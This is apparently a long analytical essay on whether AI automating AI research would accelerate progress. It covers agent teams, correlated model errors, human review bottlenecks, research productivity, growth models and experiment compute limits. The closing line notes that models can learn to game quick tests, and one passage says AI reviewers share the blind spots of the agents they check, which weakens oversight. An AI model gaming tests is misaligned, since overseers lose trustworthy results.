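Large teams are most useful when a job is too big for one agent to finish in time. *Agensh* (2026) had agents try to reproduce a document-conversion program within six hours. A single agent's version passed 34 per cent of the tests, compared with 51 per cent for 128 agents and 55 per cent for 1,024. Each doubling of the team added about 2.4 percentage points on average up to 128 agents, and about 1.4 after that. The teams also used far more computing than the single agent, so the result shows what a company can gain by spending more, but not that a team would do better than one agent on the same budget.

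The Decoder reports that a team of research agents at Anthropic outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2 per cent in the company's own tests. The task was to answer complex research questions by searching for several things at once. Like financial analysis, this work is easy to divide.

Some jobs within a team are also easier to share than others. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), a strong model led a team of cheaper ones. Two cheaper models helping with planning improved the result by 3.2 per cent over the leader working alone, and sixteen improved it by 7.1 per cent. When the cheaper models checked the work instead, their reports became less useful as the team grew.

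Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, expects the same problem to affect AI research as a whole. He thinks AI will become central to building better AI, but that adding agents and compute will bring increasing loss and repetition, so progress will be closer to linear than explosive. The diminishing gains from larger teams fit his prediction, but they come from teams whose model stayed the same, and better models may coordinate better. In *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests the planning of physical actions, the average success rate fell from 48.8 per cent with two agents to 43.1 per cent with four, but it fell relatively little for the strongest models.

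### Shared blind spots

A crowd of people can be more accurate than its members because their mistakes partly cancel out. Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose *n* forecasters are equally accurate, and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is ρ (0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match). Averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error, a measure of its typical size, to this fraction of what one forecaster would have:

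ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*

As *n* grows, the second part shrinks towards zero, leaving only the first. A group of 100 forecasters is worth about five independent ones if ρ is 0.2, and only 1.3 if ρ is 0.77.

These are realistic values. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Errors can be even more correlated across repeated answers from the same model. When small models estimated unfamiliar quantities in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the correlations were about 0.7 to 0.9 within a model and 0.4 to 0.6 between different models. A company can therefore gain something by mixing models, but much less than from equally skilled people with unrelated errors.

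Voting can also discard correct answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer, so the vote could not identify the ones that were right.

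The problem may get worse as AI improves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that the mistakes of more capable models are more alike. Such models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are harder for a similar model to notice.

### When human review becomes the slow step

Agents pass their mistakes on to one another, so a team needs a check on its work. Kim and colleagues estimated how much extra work coordination failures caused. By their measure, errors grew 17-fold when agents worked separately and nobody compared their results, but only about fourfold when a manager checked the results first. The effect on failure rates was much smaller, with the teams failing about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

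Automatic tests can do some of the checking, but they find only the faults that someone thought to test for. Another AI agent can review the work, although it may miss the same faults as the agent that wrote it. Suppose agents make 50 harmful changes to a program. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of them lets 10 through. A similar model that catches only 20 per cent, because it overlooks most of what the first agent overlooked, lets 40 through. Adding more reviewers of the same kind would not help much. People make different mistakes from the agents, which is a reason to keep them involved even when they are less skilled.

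People read slowly, so human review limits how much time agents can save. Suppose an engineer takes eight hours to write a change and a colleague takes one hour to review it. If an agent writes the change in six minutes, the total falls from 9 hours to 1.1, which is about eight times faster. Even a much faster agent could not bring the total below the one hour of review.

Human review becomes the bottleneck when agents produce changes faster than reviewers can read them. Adding agents or making them faster then only lengthens the queue. If 50 agents each finish ten changes a day, and each change takes an hour to review, they create 500 hours of reviewing a day, which is full-time work for 63 people. The company can hire more reviewers, who then have to coordinate with one another, or it can reduce how much people review.

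Less human review is fairly safe when good tests cover a change, such as a faster version of a calculation whose correct result is already known. It is riskier when the agents have chosen a research direction or changed how the company tests its models. A person may need days to judge such a decision, and a mistake can affect everything the agents do next.

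## Ideas that get harder to find

Even if coordinating took AI agents no time or effort, they would still need new ideas. If each improvement to AI makes the next one harder to find, the agents will have to do more and more research to keep progress at the same pace.

Ideas have been getting harder for human researchers to find for decades. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured this in several industries. They define research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. If 100 people improve a technology by 2 per cent a year, and a generation later it takes 200 people to do the same, research productivity has halved.

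Bloom and colleagues divided a field's research spending by the typical pay of a university graduate to get the number of graduates the money could have hired, which they call the effective number of researchers. They did this because a simple headcount would miss laboratories' spending on equipment and the higher pay of better researchers.

### Chips, crops and medicine

The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a pattern known as Moore's law. The growth rate hardly changed, but the effective number of researchers rose more than 18-fold, so research productivity fell by the same factor (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The size of the increase depends on which companies' spending counts as chip research, and other reasonable definitions give 8-fold to 26-fold.

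| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn seed | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Wheat seed | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold |
| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |

American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat per acre roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, but breeders needed far more research to keep them rising. Cotton is a partial exception, since its research productivity rose slightly if research on pests and weeds is included along with research on seeds.

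Bloom and colleagues measured research effort on heart disease and cancer by the number of published clinical trials, and results by the years of life saved as death rates fell. At the peak in the mid-1980s, each cancer trial corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, but by 2006 the figure was just over one. Research productivity had risen during the decade before the peak. Ideas in a young field can therefore become easier to find before they become harder, and AI may also have had a period when they became easier.

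Research productivity across the whole economy halved about every 13 years. This figure includes new technologies, so it counts against the idea that ideas get harder to find only within each technology, and that people make up for this by inventing new ones, as they did in moving from steam engines to electric motors to chips.

### Are ideas harder to find, or is growth?

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* comment on the paper objects to the word "harder". Chips are about 32 million times as dense as they were in the early 1970s. The next doubling adds another 32 million times the original density, so naturally it takes many more researchers than the first did. Bloom and colleagues partly agree, and suggest that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" That is the right question for recursive self-improvement, because self-sustaining acceleration means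 a rising growth rate.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) poses a more serious challenge. It uses American census and patent records from 1977 to 2021 to study separately how much research it takes to produce a patent and how much growth follows from patents. Patents per dollar of research went up. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 1 per cent more on research got about 0.26 per cent more patents, and by 2016 it got about 0.48 per cent more. The link between a firm's patents and its growth did not weaken, but the growth that patents could not explain fell.

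If Fort and colleagues are right, some of the apparent decline in research productivity has causes outside research, perhaps changes in regulation or competition. Patents are an imperfect measure, since firms do not patent every idea and some patents are trivial, but breakthrough patents per research dollar also rose. The findings explain less of the decline in chip research productivity, because Bloom and colleagues measured the technology itself, and bad regulation does not make transistors harder to shrink.

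### An equation for progress

Economists often describe this problem with a model that Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, published in 1995. Apart from a constant that sets the units, it is:

growth rate of *A* = *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

- *A* is the level of the technology, such as how efficiently AI software uses computing power. Its growth rate is the percentage by which it improves each year.
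- *L* is research effort, such as the effective number of researchers.
- λ (lambda) is how strongly progress responds to effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make it only 52 per cent faster, because some of them duplicate one another's work.
- β (beta) is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of *A* reduces the growth rate by 29 per cent for the same amount of effort.

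With a fixed number of researchers and a β above zero, growth slows down as the technology improves. Keeping growth steady requires enough new researchers to offset the harder ideas, which means that λ times the growth rate of *L* must equal β times the growth rate of *A*. Rearranging this gives the returns to research:

*r* = growth rate of *A* ÷ growth rate of *L* = λ/β

*r* is the number of times a technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. It was about 5 for chips, where the technology grew by 35 per cent a year and effort by about 7 per cent, but only about 0.3 for the whole American economy. Each doubling of chip technology made new ideas harder to find by an unusually small amount, but research productivity in chips still fell quickly because so many people joined the research.

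### When the technology does the research

A better chip cannot do a chip designer's job. The industry could use its profits to hire more engineers, but somebody first had to raise and educate them. More broadly, new ideas helped populations grow, and more people could then find more ideas, but this feedback weakened when richer families began having fewer children. If AI does the research, better AI directly increases research effort.

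Suppose that AI has taken over all research on AI software, and that a company has a fixed stock of chips. When its software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort is then *L* = *C* × *A*, where *C* is the company's computing power. Substituting this into the equation gives:

growth rate of *A* = *C*^λ × *A*^(λ − β)

Better software now adds researchers, which speeds up progress, but it also uses up easy ideas, which slows progress down. The growth rate rises if λ is larger than β (that is, if *r* is above 1), stays constant if *r* is 1, and falls if *r* is below 1.

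Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes a year. In the first row, the number of human researchers never changes.

| Researchers | λ | β | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of people | 0.6 | 0.5 | 41% longer | 23 years | 75 years |
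| AI (*r* = 1.2) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 7% shorter | 6 months | 7.5 years |
| AI (*r* = 0.7) | 0.6 | 0.86 | 20% longer | 5 years | 26 years |

Ideas get harder to find at the same rate in the first two rows, but progress slows down in one and speeds up in the other. The human record of falling research productivity therefore shows only that β is above zero, and AI progress could still speed up if λ were larger.

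Progress can accelerate at different rates for the same value of *r*. If λ and β were 0.3 and 0.25, *r* would still be 1.2, but each doubling would be only about 3 per cent shorter than the last.

In the second row, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 15 years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives two reasons not to take this literally. Slightly different equations produce growth that keeps accelerating but never reaches infinity. More importantly, growth can reach infinity only if the time for each trip around the feedback loop shrinks towards zero. If a company always needs at least a week to turn one improvement into the next, its loop will eventually stop speeding up.

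Handing research over to AI could also suddenly increase research effort. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI systems can do expert-level research at about today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Leading developers now employ thousands. If research effort rose a thousandfold and λ were 0.6, progress would immediately be 63 times faster. Even in the table's last row, where progress keeps slowing, the software would have to become about eight million times more efficient before progress slowed to its pace before the increase in effort.

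That is probably too optimistic. Bloom and colleagues point out that duplication is likely to be worse when research effort rises suddenly than over decades, so λ might be lower during such a jump. The researchers would also need computing power for their experiments. According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), when extra thinking is a poor enough substitute for experiments, software progress can accelerate by itself only if ideas get easier to find.

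### Many copies or better ones

The equation treats doubling the number of AI researchers as equivalent to making them twice as good. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible. If quantity could always replace quality, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

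Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks, some of which AI can do and some of which only people can do. AI can improve in two ways:

- Its efficiency rises when the same chips get more done on the tasks it can already do.
- Its capability rises when it becomes able to do tasks that only people could do before.

Acceleration requires AI's efficiency and capability to both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its share of the work almost instantly and then waits for people to do the rest. Improving only capability leaves a fixed number of AI systems to cover more research tasks.

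### Multiplying and adding feedback loops

People still do part of the research on AI, so it would be useful to know when progress accelerates before AI has taken over completely. Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition based on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1 per cent. Their method goes like this:

1. Find each path by which better algorithms affect the amount of improvement that researchers make in a year.
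2. Multiply the elasticities along each path.
3. Add up the results for all the paths.
4. If the total is above 1, progress accelerates by itself.

The threshold is 1 because, if algorithms are 1 per cent better and the yearly improvement is also 1 per cent larger, the percentage growth rate stays the same.

In the simplest case, past progress affects further progress through two paths. The direct path, with elasticity 1 − β, is its effect on how hard the next improvement is to find. The other path goes through AI researchers. If a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency provides 1 per cent more research effort, and λ is 0.6, this path contributes 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. Adding the two paths gives the same two cases as before. When β is 0.5, the total is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, so progress accelerates. When β is 0.86, the total is 0.14 + 0.6 = 0.74, so it does not.

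Now suppose that people still do much of the work, so algorithms that are 1 per cent better raise total research effort by only half a per cent. The second path then contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. With β at 0.5, the first path contributes 0.5, so the total is 0.8. This is below the threshold of 1, so progress slows down even though *r* is 1.2. An *r* above 1 is therefore not enough for acceleration today, and a rough calculation for 2026 by Cunningham and colleagues puts the feedback below the threshold.

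Better models also bring in revenue, which pays for more chips and data to help make still better models. Progress could therefore accelerate even if the software loop were too weak to cause this alone, although chips take longer to make than software.

Elasticities can also change, so acceleration may be temporary. Suppose a training run has two stages that cost $50 million each, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Cutting that stage's cost by 90% reduces the total from $100 million to $55 million. Cutting it by another 90% reduces the total only to $50.5 million. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. Growth could accelerate again if AI learned to improve the other stage.

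Recursive self-improvement could also involve only a narrow set of skills. AI might become extremely good at optimising algorithms, which computers can test quickly, without improving as much at running a hospital. AI research would then accelerate while most of the economy did not.

### Estimates of r

Because *r* compares two growth rates, researchers can estimate it from the history of software. Tadepalli collects several attempts. Erdil and colleagues (2024) studied chess programs, and Eth and Davidson (2025) compared the rate of improvement in several areas of software with the growth rate of their research inputs. Davidson and Houlden (2025) looked at computer vision, in which programs learn to interpret images, and Ho and Whitfill (2025) looked at computer vision and language models.

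| Estimate | Technology | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

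Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include values both above and below it. According to Chan and colleagues, if *r* stayed between about 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. They describe the data behind this as limited.

Much of the uncertainty is about how fast AI software has been improving. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5-fold a year, for the main training stage of small models, to tenfold a year, for all of AI development. If research inputs tripled every year, *r* would be about 0.4 with the low estimate, about 2.1 with the high estimate, and exactly 1 with the threefold improvement that Cunningham and colleagues use.

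Most studies also measure how much computing it takes to train a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much computing a finished model needs to do its work. Tadepalli relies mainly on a study of the computing needed to run models. It used the prices of freely downloadable models to estimate how much less computing they needed each year to reach a given score on graduate-level science questions. The study covered few models over a short period, so he combined its estimate with three based on training.

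Research effort is also hard to measure. Tadepalli uses the number of staff at AI companies, which has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year. But not all staff are researchers, and the companies have also been buying much more computing power for experiments. If those experiments account for part of the progress, staff numbers understate the research effort behind it, and *r* may be lower.

Algorithms have also improved while the computing power used in training runs grew four- or fivefold every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that some improvements help mostly in very large training runs. If AI had to find improvements without that growth in computing power, it might not do as well as people did.

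Finally, these estimates come from a few years of work by human researchers. They may not apply to a workforce a thousand times larger or to software a thousand times more efficient.

By Tadepalli's own estimate, each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the twofold gain needed to sustain the next doubling. To estimate growth in capability, he used data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50 per cent success rate. Since 2023 this length has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli combined this trend with the mix of short and long tasks in METR's tests, and calculated that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the remaining work that only people could do. This appears more than fast enough for acceleration, although his range of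 estimates includes values that are too low.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible values for each uncertain number. Both conditions for acceleration held in 49 per cent of them. He says this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on which values he chose to include, and his model leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments. The rate of efficiency progress mattered more than all the other uncertain numbers combined. Acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

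### Thorstad's case against an explosion

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond. The first fish caught are near the surface and easy to fool, but the rest are deeper and more careful, so each takes longer to catch. He argues that even a mild increase in the difficulty of finding ideas would become very large over many rounds of self-improvement, whether people or machines did the research.

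He is right that the difficulty compounds, but so does the number of researchers. Suppose β is 0.5, λ is 0.6, and AI software doubles in efficiency ten times. Ideas become 32 times harder to find, but the same chips can run 1,024 times as many AI researchers. The extra researchers would make progress 64 times faster if ideas were no harder to find, so progress ends up twice as fast as at the start. With a β of 0.86, it would end up slower than at the start. So we can't tell from the fishing argument alone whether AI progress would slow down.

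Thorstad does refute one well-known argument for an explosion. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom described progress as design effort divided by the difficulty of making improvements. He supposed that computers had been doubling in capability every 18 months with roughly constant effort, which would mean they became easier to improve as they got better. In Bostrom's model, intelligence then grows a thousandfold in under 18 months. But effort was not constant, given the 18-fold increase in chip research. Thorstad adds that computers' intelligence has grown less than their transistor counts, which rose about 33-million-fold in the best chips between 1972 and 2022.

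The newer models allow for ideas getting harder to find, as long as AI researchers multiply quickly enough to compensate. Evidence that β is above zero therefore counts against Bostrom's model but does not refute the newer ones.

Thorstad also criticises David Chalmers for relying on a single example. Chalmers argued that small differences in ability can make a large difference to design, because Alan Turing helped invent the computer and an average person did not. Thorstad replies that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than him but could not have designed a computer, so intelligence is not the same as design ability. The example also comes from the beginning of the field, before anyone had used up the easy ideas.

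A similar criticism applies to every estimate of *r*. Even if *r* is above 1 now, it may not stay there while AI improves a thousandfold. Thorstad cites a 1960 model which projected that the world's population would become infinite in 2026 if it kept accelerating as it had. The model fitted the past well, but population growth slowed when people began to have fewer children.

In AI, *r* could fall because software gets close to the best possible efficiency, or because some part of the work is hard to improve. Thorstad points out that if a tenth of an algorithm's running time cannot be shortened, the algorithm can never run more than ten times faster. Researchers can sometimes replace such an algorithm with a different one, but nobody knows how often that will be possible. These limits are good reasons to doubt growth by many orders of magnitude, but they do not rule out a shorter period of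 acceleration.

### The chess argument

The computer scientist Edward Felten, writing in 2018 for Princeton's CITP, used chess to make a different argument for diminishing returns. From the 1980s onwards, the best chess programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, rose in nearly a straight line, even though computing power and the efficiency of chess algorithms both grew exponentially.

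Felten argues that if designing intelligent machines were like playing chess, each doubling of a machine's intelligence would add only a fixed amount to its ability to design the next one. In this logarithmic case, self-improvement is barely faster than linear. He finds this plausible but does not claim to know it, and he thinks Good was wrong to call an intelligence explosion unquestionable. Thorstad reports the same pattern in Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, where exponential growth in computing power has produced roughly linear gains.

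As with Chollet's claim about physics, whether such gains look linear depends on the scale, and neither a chess rating nor the odds of winning measures how much a better program would contribute to research. Cunningham and colleagues note that the strength of the feedback loop does not depend on how one measures capability. Suppose that doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms adds 50 points to a model's test score, and that a model scoring 50 points higher does 60 per cent more research. Doubling efficiency then leads to 60 per cent more research, whatever scale the test uses.

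Felten could still be right that each doubling of efficiency will add less to research than the last, but chess ratings are weak evidence for this. His argument also leaves out that doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many copies of a model, even if no copy gets cleverer. His argument is more convincing if Tadepalli is right that research sometimes needs a better mind, which no number of ordinary ones can replace.

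Linear progress can also add up to large gains. It was enough for IBM's chess computer Deep Blue to beat Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997, and later programs became so strong that no human has a realistic chance against them.

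## Experiments, compute and other inputs that thinking cannot replace

An idea for improving AI is of little use until someone knows whether it works. Finding out often takes an experiment, and a brilliant researcher may wait as long for the result as an average one. Research may therefore speed up much less than thinking does.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out a limit on computers with many processors. Extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that they can share, so the other parts limit the total gain. The same arithmetic applies to any project in which some steps get faster and others do not. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

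1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a project takes people 90 days of thinking and programming and 10 days of waiting for experiments. An AI that works 1,000 times faster finishes the first part in about two hours, but the experiments still take 10 days. The project then takes just over 10 days instead of 100, so it goes about 10 times faster. An AI that worked a million times faster than people would save only about two more hours.

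The share of a project's time that experiments take limits how much faster thinking can speed it up. If experiments take half the time, faster thinking can at most double the project's speed, and if they take a hundredth, the limit is a factor of 100.

A feedback loop stops speeding up once its cycles cannot get any shorter. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, calculates how fast it can still grow. Suppose a cycle takes six months and each improvement leads to 1.5 times as much improvement one cycle later, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The gains can then grow by at most 50 per cent every six months, however quickly researchers work within each cycle.

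### Waiting in human science

In January 2020, scientists at Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the design of a Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome. American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. The main trial had 30,000 volunteers, and the researchers had to wait for enough of them to catch the disease. Designing the vaccine instantly would have saved only a few days out of eleven months.

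Large instruments can take longer still. Peter Higgs and other physicists predicted a new particle in 1964. The European laboratory CERN approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and started it in 2008. Physicists announced in 2012 that they had found the particle. A cleverer civilisation might have designed the collider sooner, but it would still have had to build a 27-kilometre ring of magnets.

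Some of these waits depend on money and organisation as well as on nature. Before 2020, vaccines usually took years to test. Governments and companies shortened the wait for Covid-19 vaccines by overlapping trial stages and manufacturing doses before they knew the results.

Mathematicians need hardly any equipment, yet there is little sign that mathematics has sped up and moved far ahead of the laboratory sciences. It should have done so if waiting for experiments had been the main limit on human progress. François Chollet, in the 2017 essay that MIRI answers, thought that mathematics was advancing no faster than in 1920. Other limits, such as the years it takes to train a mathematician, must have been important too.

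AI loosens several of those other limits, but it has begun to speed up some fields more than others. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI has solved open problems in mathematics but has not accelerated drug discovery or experimental biology nearly as much. Experiments may therefore limit AI more than they ever limited people, because a slow step holds back overall progress more when the other steps are fast.

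### More ideas than scientists can test

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists about how AI had changed their work (*AI in Science*, 2026). On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. About 44 per cent said that over the past two years their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as physical experiments or collecting data.

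These answers fit Amdahl's law, but they are scientists' own impressions. Hall also notes that recruiting through online panels may have attracted frequent AI users. A growing backlog does not mean that fewer experiments get done. The backlog could be useful, because a scientist with 50 untested hypotheses can start with the most promising one.

Robots could run some of the experiments. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist who has built virtual laboratories staffed by AI, told Hall that real automated laboratories can so far do mostly chemistry. Experiments on animals are much harder to automate, and the equipment can be prohibitively expensive.

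Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) uses an economic model to estimate what would happen if AI did every part of research except the physical work. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), scientists in fields such as computing and mathematics would produce 15 to 16 times as much for the same budget. In biology, chemistry and materials science, where researchers spend about 40 per cent of their time on physical work, the gain would be three- to fourfold. If those scientists kept to the same steps, Amdahl's law would limit the gain to 2.5-fold, so the model presumably lets them move time or money between tasks. With current AI, the estimated gain is about twofold in computing and 1.4-fold in chemistry. Nobody has yet measured gains like these in practice.

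### How far thinking can stand in for experiments

Amdahl's law assumes that researchers follow the same steps as before, but they would probably work differently if thinking took very little time. For example, they might spend the equivalent of months analysing old results and then run one experiment instead of ten.

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). At one extreme, buses and drivers have a σ close to 0, because a second driver is no use without a second bus. Inputs with a σ below 1 are complements, and those with a σ above 1 are substitutes. If *T* is the amount of thinking, *E* is the number of experiments, and the two have equal weight, a standard formula for their combined research effort is

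(½*T*^*k* + ½*E*^*k*)^(1/*k*), where *k* = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is 1, this becomes the square root of *T* × *E*. The table shows how much research effort grows when thinking increases while the number of experiments stays the same.

| σ | 1,000 times as much thinking | A million times as much | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 17 times | 88 times | 512 times |
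| 1 | 32 times | 1,000 times | None |
| 2 | 266 times | 250,000 times | None |

Amdahl's law corresponds to the row where σ is 0.5. The ceiling in the earlier example was 10 instead of 2 because thinking had a weight of 0.9 there instead of one half.

When σ is below 1, the ceiling would stop software from accelerating by itself, but it can be a long way off. With a σ of 0.9, research effort could grow more than a hundredfold before nearing the ceiling, which would be enough for a dramatic speed-up.

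### One set of data, two answers

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ for AI research. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. For each observation, they estimated the number of staff, average pay, compute used for research, and the cost of renting chips.

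They then looked at how companies responded as compute became much cheaper relative to staff over the decade. If compute can easily replace researchers, companies should have bought much more of it per employee. When the relative price of compute halves, a company would use twice as much per employee if σ is 1, and the same amount if σ is 0.

Whitfill and Wu did the calculation in two ways, which differ in what they count as the input that researchers need.

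| Input | Its price compared with pay | Estimated σ | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute for research | Fell | 2.58 | Thinking can easily replace compute |
| Number of experiments near the size of the largest models | Rose | −0.10 | Thinking can hardly replace experiments at all |

With a σ of 2.58, companies would use about six times as much compute per employee if the price of compute halved. In theory, σ cannot be negative, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

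Near-frontier experiments became more expensive because the largest models grew so quickly. Suppose a company tests its ideas on models a tenth the size of its best one. If training its best model takes 100 times as much compute as before, each test does too, and that increase can easily outweigh cheaper chips. Which of the two answers is right therefore depends on whether researchers need to test ideas on such large models.

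Neither estimate is reliable. The data on research compute were especially poor. The news site The Information had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied this ratio to every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate treats total compute as the input. If that were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed σ, but σ fell from 2.58 to about zero.

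OpenAI's ratio would mean that experiments took about a quarter of the compute it used for research and training combined. Cunningham and colleagues say that AI laboratories often use a large part of their compute for experiments. They list how companies divide their research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI models as one of the most important facts companies could publish.

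### Smaller experiments and better choices

Software can't make volunteers in a vaccine trial catch a disease sooner, but more efficient training code can reduce the compute an AI experiment needs, because the experiment is itself a computation. However, if an AI company uses that efficiency gain to train a more ambitious model, it can run no more near-frontier experiments than before.

Researchers can also test ideas on much smaller models. If results from a model that takes a thousandth of the compute reliably predict results in a large one, a company can run 1,000 experiments with the compute that one would otherwise take. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed reduction in compute per experiment allows more experiments but does not remove the bottleneck. To keep accelerating with the same chips, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests. This is harder for improvements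 that help mainly in very large training runs.

Better judgement about which ideas to test also reduces the number of experiments needed. Suppose AI agents propose 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are good, and the company can run 20 experiments a month. Testing everything would take more than four years. A reviewer who approves nine of the good ideas and a tenth of the bad ones reduces the list to 108, which takes about five months to test. If the reviewer improves and approves only a hundredth of the bad ones, the list shrinks by more than another four-fifths, to about 19, which takes about a month to test.

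### Researchers sped up 1,000 times

Chollet wrote that human brains were never "a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. In a reply that MIRI published, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what would happen if AI researchers' brains ran 1,000 times faster in a virtual world where the researchers could still use ordinary computers but could not do new experiments in physics or biology.

To researchers who thought 1,000 times as fast, a one-hour test would feel like six weeks, and a three-month training run would feel like 250 years. Yudkowsky expected them to choose smaller experiments that finished sooner. He guessed that progress might be 50 times as fast, rather than 1,000 times, so a decade's work would take about ten weeks. He also guessed that giving ordinary researchers processors 1,000 times as fast would speed up progress by at most a factor of five.

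His example is a good answer to Chollet's claim, since it is hard to believe that such researchers would make no difference. The number 50 is only a guess, but it is close to what a more recent model gives. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes an equation by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

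In Greenblatt's equation, a thousandfold increase in labour makes progress about 45 times faster, and a thousandfold increase in compute makes it about 22 times faster. Greenblatt therefore gives compute much more weight than Yudkowsky did.

The equation assumes that σ is 1. If σ were 0.5, with the same weights, the sped-up researchers would make progress only about 2.2 times faster. Yudkowsky's estimate therefore depends on researchers being fairly good at replacing experiments with thought, and the data on AI companies did not establish whether they are.

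Even a σ of 1 makes self-sustaining acceleration harder. When the amount of compute is fixed, only the labour part of research effort grows as software improves. With Greenblatt's weights, acceleration then sustains itself only if the returns to research, *r*, are above 1/0.55, or about 1.8, instead of 1. Among the central estimates from the history of software, only the estimate of 1.89 for language models is that high.

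### Results that no automatic test can score

An experiment is useful only if someone can tell what its result means. Software can check a mathematical proof, but as Mihai Codreanu explained to Hall, scientists have to make a protein and test it in a living system to find out whether an AI predicted its function correctly.

Checking AI's work already takes up some of the time it saves. Codreanu said that, of the scientists who save time with AI, 89 per cent spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its work, and 46 per cent spend more than a quarter. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists followed up about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checks or changes. They did so more often when the request required more expertise, so checking may take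 up more of the work as AI takes on harder research.

Some results in AI research can be checked quickly, and others can't. An agent can find out in minutes whether new code runs faster. It takes much longer to learn whether a new training method makes a model more honest, or whether a research direction will still look good in a year. A quick test may not help, because models can learn to game it.

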